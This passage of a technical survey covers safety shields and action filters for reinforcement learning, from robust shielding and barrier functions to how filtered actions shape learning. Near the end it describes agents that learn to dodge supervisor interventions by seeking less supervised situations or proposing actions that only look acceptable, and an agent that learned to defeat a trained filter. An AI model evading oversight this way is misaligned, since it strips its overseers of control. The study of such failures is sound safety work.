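|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% to 44.5% | 44.5% | 69% | No shield exists |
| 100 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 17.6% | 32% | Flying straight with probability up to 16% |
| 20,000 | 9.6% to 10.4% | 10.4% | 19.8% | Either choice |

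The guarantee requires every interval to contain the true transition probability. A grid with 225 cells and five actions has up to 225² × 5 = 253,125 transitions, so for 95% confidence overall, each interval may be wrong with a probability of only about two in ten million. This makes the intervals only about two and a half times as wide as ordinary 95% intervals. The confidence does not fall over a long run, because if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the limit holds in every episode during and after training.

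Sampling alone cannot rule out an unobserved transition. A gust that blows a drone into a building once in a million flights may be missing from the data. The engineer therefore has to know which transitions are possible, or supply a minimum probability for any transition that exists. With a minimum of 1%, for example, the list of next states is complete (at the chosen confidence) once the lower bounds on the observed transitions' probabilities add up to more than 99%.

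The method gets its data from a simulator, which can start from any state and try any action, so the violations needed for learning happen in simulation. The simulator only has to cover what is relevant to the rule. In the Pac-Man test, the coins can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways, but the shield ignores them and needs only 4,624 states. The guarantee applies to the environment that produced the samples, so a simulator with calmer wind than the real city would produce a shield that is too lenient.

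Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of media streaming, the bomb grid and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state–action pair. At 20,000 per pair, the 225-cell grid needs 22.5 million samples, far fewer than RECREG's bound would require. The robust shields met the required safety level in every test where they could be built. With few samples, the agents earned little reward, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man no shield could be built that met the requirement. With more samples, the reward approached that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. An agent whose shield treated the estimated frequencies as exact often earned more, but it frequently broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate.

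For strict limits, the evidence that the shield works comes from the proof. Four of the six tests allowed violations in half of all runs, so they provide little evidence about strict limits. Each evaluation also used only 15 episodes, and an agent that breaks the rule in 5% of runs has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation.

### Inferring an automaton from experience

Even without a simulator, a shield can generalize from past violations. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn an automaton of the environment during training and regularly rebuild the shield from it.

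The learning algorithm starts with a tree that contains every sequence of actions and events so far, with the outcome of each. It then merges branches that seem to lead to the same situation. Suppose a robot starts beside a cliff, moves up and right, and falls when it moves down. In a later episode, it reaches the same cell by moving up, up, down and right. If the algorithm has merged the two sequences, the shield blocks "down", although the robot has never tried it after the second sequence.

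The standard version of this algorithm merges two branches unless the data contradict the merge. Early in training there is little data, so the algorithm would merge situations that are really different, and the shield would block harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two branches only if the branches share a long enough continuation. They also change the safety game so that any transition missing from the automaton leads to a safe state. The agent can then try new actions, and the shield blocks an action only if, according to the learned automaton, it can lead to a violation.

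The shield therefore cannot prevent the first violation of each kind. Waga and colleagues prove safety only in the limit, if the agent eventually explores all allowed actions and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. The environment must also be deterministic once the shield has observed all outside events, such as the amount of water flowing into a tank. They removed other randomness from their test environments.

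In all seven environments, with 30 runs in each, the new shield led to fewer training episodes with violations than either unshielded learning or "safe padding". Safe padding keeps the agent away from states that a learned model marks as dangerous, but does not merge similar situations. In a car-racing game, episodes with violations fell by 77% compared with unshielded learning, while in a small grid shared with a randomly moving robot, they fell from about 7,000 to 5,600.

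Merging can also make the learned policy less safe. In the grid, the finished policy was safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for unshielded learning, probably because the shield had blocked useful exploration. But in a taxi game, the share of safe episodes rose from 57% to 100%. The shield lengthened training runs by up to two and a half hours.

### Simulating ahead in a neural network

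Counting visits and merging branches both fail when the agent observes the world through a camera, because it almost never sees the same image twice. Approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), which Goodall and Belardinelli introduced in 2023, uses a neural network that learns to predict how the environment will change. They also built a version of RECREG that likewise uses a learned model, taken from the learning system DreamerV3.

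The network compresses the images seen so far into a short list of numbers and predicts how this list will change after each action. An additional output predicts violations. Before each real step, RECREG uses the network to simulate 512 possible futures, each 30 or 50 steps long. Each future starts with the proposed action, and the backup policy chooses the remaining actions. The step limit is 1%, so the backup policy takes over if six or more of the futures contain a violation.

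The researchers tested this on Seaquest, with only pixels as observations. The first rule required the submarine to avoid enemies, never run out of oxygen and surface only with a diver on board. The second required it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The table gives averages over five runs, with violation rates in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Method | First rule: return | First rule: violation rate | Second rule: return | Second rule: violation rate |
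|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without a constraint | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |

The first rule nearly describes good play, so even the unconstrained agent broke it fairly rarely. Under the second rule, both shields cut violations at least sevenfold without reducing the return. RECREG earned a higher return than AMBS and broke the rules slightly more often, but most of these differences are within the variation between runs. If the rates are per step, as their size suggests, RECREG broke the first rule about once every 2,300 steps, in episodes that can last 27,000 steps.

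In three robot navigation tasks, also from camera images, RECREG reduced violations by a factor of 9 to 23 compared with unconstrained DreamerV3, but gave up between 22% and 62% of the return. (The next section covers other filters for continuous control.)

These shields offer no guarantee that an engineer could rely on beforehand. Goodall and Belardinelli's results for small environments carry over only if the learned network is accurate enough, which nobody can check for situations the agent has not yet met. Even with a perfect network, limiting the risk to 1% at each of 27,000 steps would not limit the risk over a whole episode.

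### What each method needs beforehand

All of these methods need a correct rule and correct labels. The table ranks them by what else the engineer has to supply, starting with the most demanding. It includes the shields that Corsi and colleagues combine as a robot discovers obstacles, because the engineer in that case knows how the robot moves but has no map. The last four methods learn about at least some dangers by encountering them, unless the data come from elsewhere.

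| Method | What the engineer must supply | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| ProbShield, or RECREG with known probabilities | Every transition probability that matters to the rule | From the first step (for RECREG, with the corrected budget) |
| Shields combined during the run | A model of the robot's motion, and obstacles that stand still | From the first step |
| Robust shielding | A simulator, and either the list of possible transitions or their minimum probability | From the first step after sampling, with the chosen confidence |
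| RECREG with an estimated model | A sufficient horizon | After enough visits to every state–action pair |
| RECREG without a model | A sufficient horizon | In the limit |
| Learned automaton | Observations of all outside events that affect the result | In the limit |
| Simulation in a neural network | A horizon for the simulations | Only if the network is accurate |

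## Correcting continuous actions

Most of the shields so far choose among a few actions, such as opening or closing a valve. A car's controller chooses an acceleration, and a robot's controller chooses a target for every joint. These are real numbers, so a shield cannot check each of the infinitely many actions and give the agent a list of the safe ones.

Rounding continuous actions to a fixed set of values gives the shield a finite list to check. If a car may brake only at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 m/s², the list has six actions. But a humanoid robot with 29 joints and ten positions per joint has 10²⁹ combinations, too many to check individually. A shield could instead describe the safe actions by their limits. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) does this by shrinking the agent's full range of actions to a box of safe ones, which must have the same centre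 as the full range. For a car that can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², that centre is coasting, so the method fails whenever coasting is unsafe.

Enforcers for continuous actions therefore usually let the agent propose any action and then pass, adjust or replace it. Such an enforcer is called a safety filter.

### Where the car can still stop

A violation can become unavoidable before it happens, as with the car at the cliff, so a filter must identify which states are still safe.

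In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call a set K of states control-invariant if the available controls can keep the system in K forever from any starting state in K. The largest such set with no rule-breaking states is the continuous counterpart of a shield's winning region.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at speed v, at distance d, and can brake at up to 5 m/s². It needs v²/10 metres to stop, so the largest control-invariant set is

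K = {(d, v) : d ≥ v²/10}.

Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so a car that starts in K stays there. Smaller control-invariant sets also keep the car from hitting the wall, but they make the filter intervene earlier. For example, the set d ≥ v²/4 leaves enough room to stop when braking at only 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, the filter would have to act 100 metres from the wall instead of 40.

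The safe set is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop, and a filter designed for a stopping distance of 40 metres will act too late.

### Switching and adjusting

The simplest filter keeps a backup controller ready and switches to it when the agent's action would leave K. This design is known as simplex. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows state s after action a, and let β be the backup controller. In essentials, the rule that Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give is

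executed action = a if f(s, a) is in K, and β(s) otherwise.

The same principle protects human pilots. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student who lost consciousness during a turn over Arizona in 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

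A filter can also look for the safe action closest to the proposed one. This is called projection. In the form that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, use, with the safety condition written in terms of K, it is

executed action = the ã that minimises ½‖ã − a‖², subject to f(s, ã) being in K.

Some methods replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one and assume that the set of safe actions is convex, meaning that it contains every action between any two of its members. If the set isn't convex, there may be no single closest action. For example, when an obstacle lies straight ahead, steering left and steering right may be equally close to the original action.

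Now suppose the car is 45 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, decides every 0.5 seconds, and the agent proposes to coast. Coasting for one step would leave 35 metres, but the car would still need 40 to stop, so both filters reject it. The switching filter brakes at 5 m/s². The projection filter looks for the smallest braking rate a that keeps the car in K. After half a second, the speed is 20 − 0.5a and the distance is 35 + 0.125a, so the condition is

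(20 − 0.5a)² / 10 ≤ 35 + 0.125a,

which simplifies to a² − 85a + 200 ≤ 0. The smallest solution is about 2.4 m/s².

| | Coasting | Switching | Smallest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking during the step | 0 | 5 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| Speed afterwards | 20 m/s | 17.5 m/s | 18.8 m/s |
| Distance left | 35 m | 35.6 m | 35.3 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 40 m | 30.6 m | 35.3 m |

The correction is the smallest possible only for the current step. It uses all 5 metres of slack at once, so the car has to brake fully from then on. The switching filter preserves the slack. If the agent keeps proposing to coast, this filter brakes fully until the speed has fallen to 10 m/s, when one step of coasting uses exactly those 5 metres and becomes acceptable.

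Both filters need some description of K, which is hard to find for complicated machines. Hamilton and colleagues also describe implicit filters, which simulate the backup controller from the next state and check that it breaks no rule. The simulation must run until the system is permanently safe, for instance until the car has stopped. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues describes a predictive version of projection, which searches for a whole plan that ends in a permanently safe state and executes only its first action. If the search fails at the next step, the filter keeps following the old plan.

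### Barrier functions

A filter that waits for the edge of K may brake abruptly. Barrier functions allow it to start earlier and more gently. A barrier function h is a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the car, h = d − v²/10, which is the slack in metres. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that at every moment some available action satisfies

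ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The slack may shrink, but ever more slowly as it runs out, and at zero it may not shrink at all. Ames and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a controller that always satisfies this inequality never leaves the set.

When the car brakes at rate a, its slack changes at the rate −v + va/5. With α(h) = c·h, the condition becomes

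a ≥ 5(1 − c·h/v).

The constant c determines how early the filter acts. At 20 m/s, the filter starts to brake 60 metres from the wall if c is 1, and 50 metres away if c is 2. At 45 metres, it requires braking at 3.75 m/s² if c is 1 and 2.5 m/s² if c is 2. If c is 4, it still allows coasting at 45 metres, which the table shows is unsafe when the car cannot change its action for half a second. The proof assumes continuous control, so an engineer has to account for the length of a step when choosing c.

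In many machines, the action enters the equations of motion linearly. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in the action, and the closest safe action is the solution of a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Finding h is harder, especially when obstacles move, as Krasowski and colleagues note. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) constructs h automatically from a convex control-invariant set, with one parameter for how strongly the filter intervenes.

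### Rules with a margin

Signal temporal logic extends temporal rules to quantities that vary continuously over time. It also measures by how much a run satisfies or breaks a rule. For example, the formula

G[0, 5] (d ≥ 2)

requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from the wall for the next five seconds. Its margin, which the literature calls the degree of robustness, is the lowest value of d − 2 during that time. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² from 45 metres until it stops, it ends up 5 metres from the wall, and the margin is +3. If it makes the smallest correction and then brakes fully, it stops right at the wall, and the margin is −2. To enforce this rule, the filter would have to treat the wall as 2 metres closer.

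*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this logic to driving. Under a yes-or-no verdict, a driver who briefly exceeds the speed limit to avoid an obstacle would count the same as any other speeder.

### Traffic rules at sea

*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) enforces the international rules for avoiding collisions on a simulated container ship. It expresses the rules in temporal logic with time limits. When two ships' courses cross, for example, the ship giving way must make a clear turn within 130 seconds, and the danger of collision must be over within 200 seconds. A ship with the right of way must keep its course and speed.

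A state machine tracks which rule applies. If the ship has to give way, the enforcer searches for manoeuvres that satisfy the rule and offers the agent only the actions that begin one. If the ship has the right of way, the agent can only carry on. The enforcer also predicts every position the other ship could reach in the next three minutes. If the two ships could collide in that time, an emergency controller takes over. The ship moves through continuous space, but the agent picks from 49 discrete actions, which keeps the search manageable. Krasowski and Althoff leave continuous actions with projection to future work.

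They trained ten agents of each kind and tested them on 600 constructed encounters and 49 taken from recorded traffic off the US coast.

| Encounters | Agent | Reached the goal | Collided | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Penalty for collisions | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Constructed | Penalty for collisions and risky encounters | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Constructed | Rules enforced | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |
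| Recorded | Penalty for collisions | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 |
| Recorded | Penalty for collisions and risky encounters | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| Recorded | Rules enforced | 78.2% | 0% | 0 |

With enforcement, agents thus reached the goal 4 to 7 percentage points less often than with the better of the two penalties. In the constructed encounters, the drop was far larger when the researchers switched enforcement on only after training, as the next section describes.

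The zero for violations of the formal rules in the last columns follows from a proof, but the zero for collisions is a test result. The law requires ships to minimise risk in an emergency without defining what that means, so there was no precise requirement to verify. The evidence is still good, with no collision in about 6,000 constructed runs, but the tests cover only two ships at a time and assume perfect observation of the other ship. With three ships, the law can require incompatible manoeuvres.

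### FAITH: a filter that also limits harm

Nobody has an exact control-invariant set for a humanoid robot with 29 joints, so *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) trains neural networks to filter actions. The engineer supplies a measure of harm, such as how far any part of the robot's body has entered a protected area. A safety critic learns Q(s, a), the worst harm that will ever occur if the robot takes action a in state s and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The action is safe if Q is zero or less.

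Another network learns to correct the agent's action a to an action ã that minimises

‖ã − a‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, ã) + δ),

where δ is a small safety margin and λ a large weight. The first term keeps the correction small, and the other penalises predicted harm. This approximates projection, but it also works when no action is safe. If the car is only 35 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, projection has no solution. FAITH's formula would still favour full braking, which reduces the speed of the crash to about 7 m/s.

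Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated humanoid that had to walk near protected areas, sometimes after being pushed. They compared it with a barrier function that models the robot as a simple body that can change its velocity freely. Each figure is based on 4,096 runs.

| Filter | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | After a push: safe runs | After a push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
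| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier function, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier function, moderate setting | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In the walking test, FAITH was as safe as the most cautious barrier function and lost much less return. After a push, it was safer than that barrier function by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. Its return was lower because the robot learned to fall away from the protected area, which did not count as unsafe, instead of trying to keep its balance. Zhang and colleagues also ran the filter on a real humanoid but published no safety statistics for those trials.

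### Dyna-SAuR: staying where the model is reliable

FAITH's critic learns from violations in simulation. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, which is meant to prevent failures during training as well. It starts with some recorded data and a definition of failure, and trains several neural networks to model what each action will do. The model is uncertain where the networks' predictions disagree. The filter learns inside this model to avoid both failures and uncertain regions. The agent then explores the environment under the filter, and the new data make the model reliable in more places, so the next filter can be less strict.

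In each state, the filter draws a straight boundary between safe and unsafe actions and moves any unsafe action to the nearest point on the safe side. Suppose the car's actions range from −1 (full acceleration) to 1 (full braking). At 45 metres, the boundary would ideally be at 0.48, or braking at 2.4 m/s².

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR with ten random seeds on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a goal near the limit of its track, and no seed had more than one failure during training. The other task used a walking robot with a 17-dimensional state. Across both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the methods they compared it with, including one with a Lagrangian penalty. It earned at least as much reward as the other safe methods, but less than a model-based learner without safety measures. With the walking robot, the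 reward soon stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues list exploration in such large state spaces as a limitation.

### What is lost when the filter is learned

An exact filter has a proof that covers every state in K and every policy, provided that the model is right, whereas the evidence for a learned filter is test results. Zhang and colleagues state that FAITH has no formal guarantee, because the critic discounts future harm, λ is finite and the networks make errors. Dyna-SAuR's safety carries over to the real environment only as far as its model is accurate in the regions it treats as certain. If all its networks make the same mistake about a region, their predictions agree, so the filter treats the region as certain and may not keep the agent away.

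Testing cannot fully replace the proof. A filter with no failures in 4,096 runs could plausibly still have a true failure rate as high as one in 1,400 runs. Hobbs and colleagues cite a commercial aviation standard under which a failure is "extremely improbable" only at a rate of about one in a billion flight hours.

Learning can speed up an exact filter that is too slow. Wabersich and colleagues do this with their barrier filter, and note that the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version. For the car, an engineer could recover the guarantee by checking each learned correction against d ≥ v²/10 and braking fully if the check fails. The humanoid can't be checked this way because no safe set is known for it.

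## How blocked and replaced actions affect learning

A learning algorithm updates its estimates from records, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. When a shield or filter replaces an action, the designer has to decide whether to record the action the agent proposed or the one the environment executed. This choice affects what the agent later proposes and how it behaves if someone removes the enforcer.

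### Which action gets the reward

Suppose the grid robot faces water and has two actions, "forward" and "turn". Turning earns a reward of 1. Moving forward would drown the robot and earn −10. Either action ends the episode. A post-shield replaces every "forward" with "turn". The agent starts with a Q-value of 0 for both actions and occasionally tries each at random. The table gives the Q-values it converges to.

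| Record after a blocked "forward" | Q(forward) | Q(turn) | What the agent then proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forward" earned 1 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| "Turn" earned 1 | 0 | 1 | Turn |
| "Forward" earned 1, minus a penalty of 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | Turn |
| "Turn" earned 1, and "forward" would have earned −10 | −10 | 1 | Turn |

When a shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the agent may credit the result to the action it proposed. Proposing the unsafe action then has the same result as proposing the safe one, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield always replaces the unsafe action, but the shield then has to stay on after training.

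Crediting the executed action seems to work better, but it leaves "forward" at its starting value of 0. If that value had been 5, the robot would propose "forward" forever, apart from its random tries, and no experience would correct the estimate. A neural network can overestimate "forward" even without a high starting value, by generalising from states in which moving forward earned high rewards.

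Penalizing blocked proposals solves this problem, and in this example any positive penalty is enough. Unlike an actual violation, a blocked proposal brings no gain, because the agent receives only what the replacement earns, minus the penalty. It would do better to propose the replacement itself.

The last option records both actions, but it requires an estimate of what the blocked action would have done. Hamilton and colleagues describe, but did not test, a design that takes this estimate from the filter's own simulation. Alshiekh and colleagues' agents also learn about several actions at once, but without a simulation. The executed action gets its reward, and each blocked proposal gets either the same reward or a punishment. If an agent ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it makes four updates in one step.

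With a pre-shield, the agent always executes the action it proposes. It learns nothing about "forward" in front of water, so its estimate for that action there stays at the starting value.

When actions are continuous, a filter can turn many different proposals into the same action. In the earlier example of a car 45 metres from a wall, projection, which makes the smallest correction, turns every proposal to brake at less than 2.4 m/s² into braking at 2.4. If the agent credits its proposals, they all have the same value, so there is no signal for which direction to adjust them. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction provides one. Krasowski and colleagues compared several ways of recording corrected actions for learning on two benchmarks. A penalty for changed actions worked best, especially with projection, and the signal it provides may help explain why. Recording the executed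 action helped with projection but impaired learning when the filter replaced unsafe actions outright. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen.

The learning algorithm also limits which action can be recorded. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn only from the current policy's own actions, so they must record the action the policy proposed, according to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024). Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can learn from actions from other sources, so they can also treat the filter as an expert and record the filter's corrected action.

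Markgraf and colleagues distinguish two ways to build a projection filter into training. The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, in which case the policy may output unsafe actions, or as part of the policy, which then gives unsafe actions a probability of zero.

### Why a shielded agent can still converge

Let φ(s, a) be the action that the environment executes when the agent proposes a in state s. If the agent records its proposals, it experiences an environment with these transition probabilities and rewards:

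P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and R_φ(s, a) = R(s, φ(s, a)).

The environment combined with a shield or safety filter is still a Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on this one. Alshiekh and colleagues made this argument for shields in 2017, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) made it for filters.

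The argument holds only if the agent observes everything the shield's decision depends on, which usually includes the states of the safety automaton and the abstraction. The shield must also stay the same throughout training. If it picks replacements at random, it must always use the same probabilities in the same situation. A shield that engineers rebuild during training, or a filter that is still learning, does not count as a fixed shield until it stops changing.

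The algorithm's own requirements still apply, such as trying every action in every state infinitely often. But a shielded robot that records its proposed actions only has to propose walking into the water, which is harmless.

Oh and colleagues also prove that the filter need not lower final performance. They assume a perfect filter, which passes every action that keeps the system inside the largest control-invariant safe set and replaces every other action with one that does. All episodes must start in that set, and rewards must be bounded. The actions that can reach the environment are then exactly the safe ones, so

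max over proposals a of {R(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)]} = max over safe actions ã of {R(s, ã) + γE[V(s′)]}.

The left side is the Bellman equation for the filtered environment, and the right side is the Bellman equation for an agent restricted to safe actions. When γ is below 1, each equation has a single solution, so the two solutions are the same. An optimal policy for the filtered environment, run through the same filter, therefore achieves the same expected return as the best safe policy.

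The comparison is with the best *safe* policy. In the earlier example of two routes, a filter that rules out the risky short route reduces the agent's return from 9.5 to 9. The rule causes this loss, and any other way of obeying it would reduce the return by at least as much. A filter that is stricter than necessary reduces the return further, because the agent can do no better than the best policy the filter allows.

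*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) aims instead to learn the optimal policy of the *unrestricted* task while obeying a restriction during training. If a supervisor always blocks an action in a certain state, the agent never learns that action's value there. But if the restriction depends on how the agent reached the state, the agent may still be able to try every action. For example, a robot that may not move right twice in a row can still try "right" in a given cell by entering it from below. If it may move right only after two moves up, it can never try "right" in the two lowest rows of the grid. For known, deterministic environments, Chen derives a necessary and sufficient condition under which the agent can still learn the unrestricted optimum. The resulting policy may break the restriction once the supervisor is removed, so the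 method suits temporary restrictions, such as sparing a faulty motor, better than lasting safety rules.

### Learning rules that ignore changed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse agents that record the executed action. They define a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to the standard Markov decision process. This function gives the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. It can represent a shield, a human who sometimes intervenes, or a damaged motor.

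Q-learning looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[max Q(s′, a′)],

where a is the executed action. P_A does not appear in this equation, so its solution is the optimal policy for an environment in which nobody changes any actions. Other learning rules give different results, as a small example shows. A robot can go to a storeroom, where it always earns 1, or to a workshop, where it can do a fast job for 10 or a careful job for 2. A supervisor stops the fast job nine times out of ten, and each stop costs 1. Proposing the fast job therefore earns 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 on average.

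| Learning rule | Where the robot goes | What it would propose in the workshop | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Workshop | Fast job | 0.1 |
| Sarsa, using executed actions | Storeroom | Fast job | 1 |
| Direct reward maximisation | Workshop | Careful job | 2 |

Q-learning values the workshop at 10, the reward for a fast job that nobody stops. Sarsa, a related algorithm, updates its estimates with the next action instead of the best one available. If it uses the next *executed* action, it values the workshop at 0.1 and avoids it. This version accounts for future interventions but not for the one that applies to its current proposal. Direct reward maximisation, which includes evolution strategies, compares whole policies by total reward, so it accounts for every intervention.

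Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Sarsa converge to these solutions if the environment executes every action in every state infinitely often. The proof for this version of Sarsa also assumes that a solution exists. Under an absolute shield, blocked actions are never executed, so their values stay at their initial values, as in the second row of the robot's table.

The result also depends on which actions the robot records. If it records the actions it proposes, Q-learning gives the fast job a value of 0.1 and chooses the careful one. Langlois and Everitt note that the designer can choose to record proposals only if the change to an action depends only on the policy's output in the current state. A supervisor who inspects the rest of the policy before deciding does not meet this condition.

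An agent that accounts for interventions has an incentive to avoid those that reduce its reward. It can do so by proposing acceptable actions, as its designers want, but also by seeking out situations with less supervision or proposing actions that only look acceptable to the supervisor. An agent that ignores interventions has no such incentive, but it also fails to avoid events that damage its ability to act. Langlois and Everitt observed both patterns in small test environments. They also cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a trained action filter. Errors in a filter are therefore a greater concern when the agent trains with the filter in place, because the agent can learn to exploit them for reward.

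An agent that ignores the shield may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to intervene repeatedly. In robots, this can cause chattering, a jerky back-and-forth motion that occurs when the controller keeps pushing against a limit and the shield keeps stopping it. An agent that adapts to the shield may come to depend on it, because unsafe proposals have no bad consequences while the shield is there.

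### How often agents become dependent

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations. The agents used PPO or SAC to learn to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The researchers used both switching filters and filters that make the smallest correction, each in an explicit version (with a formula for the safe set) and an implicit one. After training, each agent performed its task 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

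The table gives results for PPO on two-dimensional docking with the explicit switching filter. The spacecraft had to obey a speed limit that decreased as it approached its target.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it | Steps in violation without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1 of 759 |
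| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
| Filter, executed action recorded | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

The agents in the third row succeeded almost as often without the filter, but they then broke the speed limit in two thirds of their steps. They had learned to fly too fast and let the filter slow them down. When training included a penalty for interventions, violations almost disappeared.

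Success dropped more clearly when the implicit switching filter was removed. Agents trained without a penalty succeeded in 92% of runs with the filter and 34% without it. For agents trained with the penalty, success still fell from 73% to 46%, so the penalty did not prevent dependence here. In three dimensions, however, agents trained with the penalty did as well without the filter (92%) as with it (89%). Within one configuration, some seeds led to dependence and others did not. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence, and that a penalty for interventions reduces it.

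When PPO recorded actions that its policy did not choose, the agents never docked (last row of the table). On the pendulum, PPO agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the filter but an average of only 65 without it. SAC, which can learn from such actions, balanced the pendulum equally well with or without the filter.

Overall, Hamilton and colleagues prefer training without a filter and with a penalty for violations. If training has to be safe, they recommend a filter with a penalty for interventions. They prefer the explicit switching filter because it intervenes late, which lets the agent explore more. They ranked the configurations by performance without the filter, which is the right test for an engineer who plans to remove it. The order can change if the filter stays on. In the table, agents that trained with the filter and a penalty docked in 88% of filtered runs, compared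 with 67% for those that trained without a filter.

Hamilton and colleagues also found that PPO benefits more than SAC from training with a filter. The docking tasks provide little evidence for this, because SAC hardly learned them. In the two-dimensional task with the explicit switching filter, SAC succeeded in at most 6% of runs under every configuration. They point out that the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind.

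Hamilton and colleagues began their study in response to unfair comparisons in earlier work. When they tried to replicate that work with the original code, they found that some researchers had given easier starting positions only to the safe agents, or had tuned the settings of only the safe method. Others had let ordinary agents continue after a crash, so these agents also had to learn how to recover from an impossible situation. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. Many studies also reported results from only one random seed. Claims that shielding speeds up learning, such as those for WiseML, need checking for these problems.

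### Training with the filter that will stay on

More recent work mostly assumes that the filter remains in place after training, so the agent and the filter need to work well together. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor with PPO to follow a figure eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would have taken the quadrotor outside it. Their filter was a predictive version of projection. The agent received a penalty equal to the squared size of the filter's correction times a weight. The highest possible return was 250.

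| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The agent with the best filtered return lost 85% of that return without the filter. Raising the penalty weight to 10 lowered the filtered return by less than 2%, and agents no longer lost return on average when the filter was removed. A weight of 100 lowered the filtered return further. But the unfiltered returns at a weight of 10 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50, and agents broke the rule without the filter at every weight. The earlier argument that any positive penalty is enough assumes that the agent has learned exact values and no longer acts at random,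 so in practice the engineer has to tune the weight.

The best agent trained with the filter performed only about 2% better than the best agent trained without one, well within the variation between runs. In trials on a real quadrotor, the difference was about 1%. The filter helped much more during training, cutting the share of steps that violated constraints from at least 67% to about 0.2%. Some violations remained because the filter used softened constraints so that it could always find a solution.

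In simulation, agents trained with filtered actions and safe starting states reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than standard agents. Each step took about five times as long, however, so training probably took more hours. Some of the improvement came from starting training episodes only from states that the filter had certified as safe, which the standard agents did not do. This change alone made learning considerably faster. In the final test, all agents started from the same 100 states.

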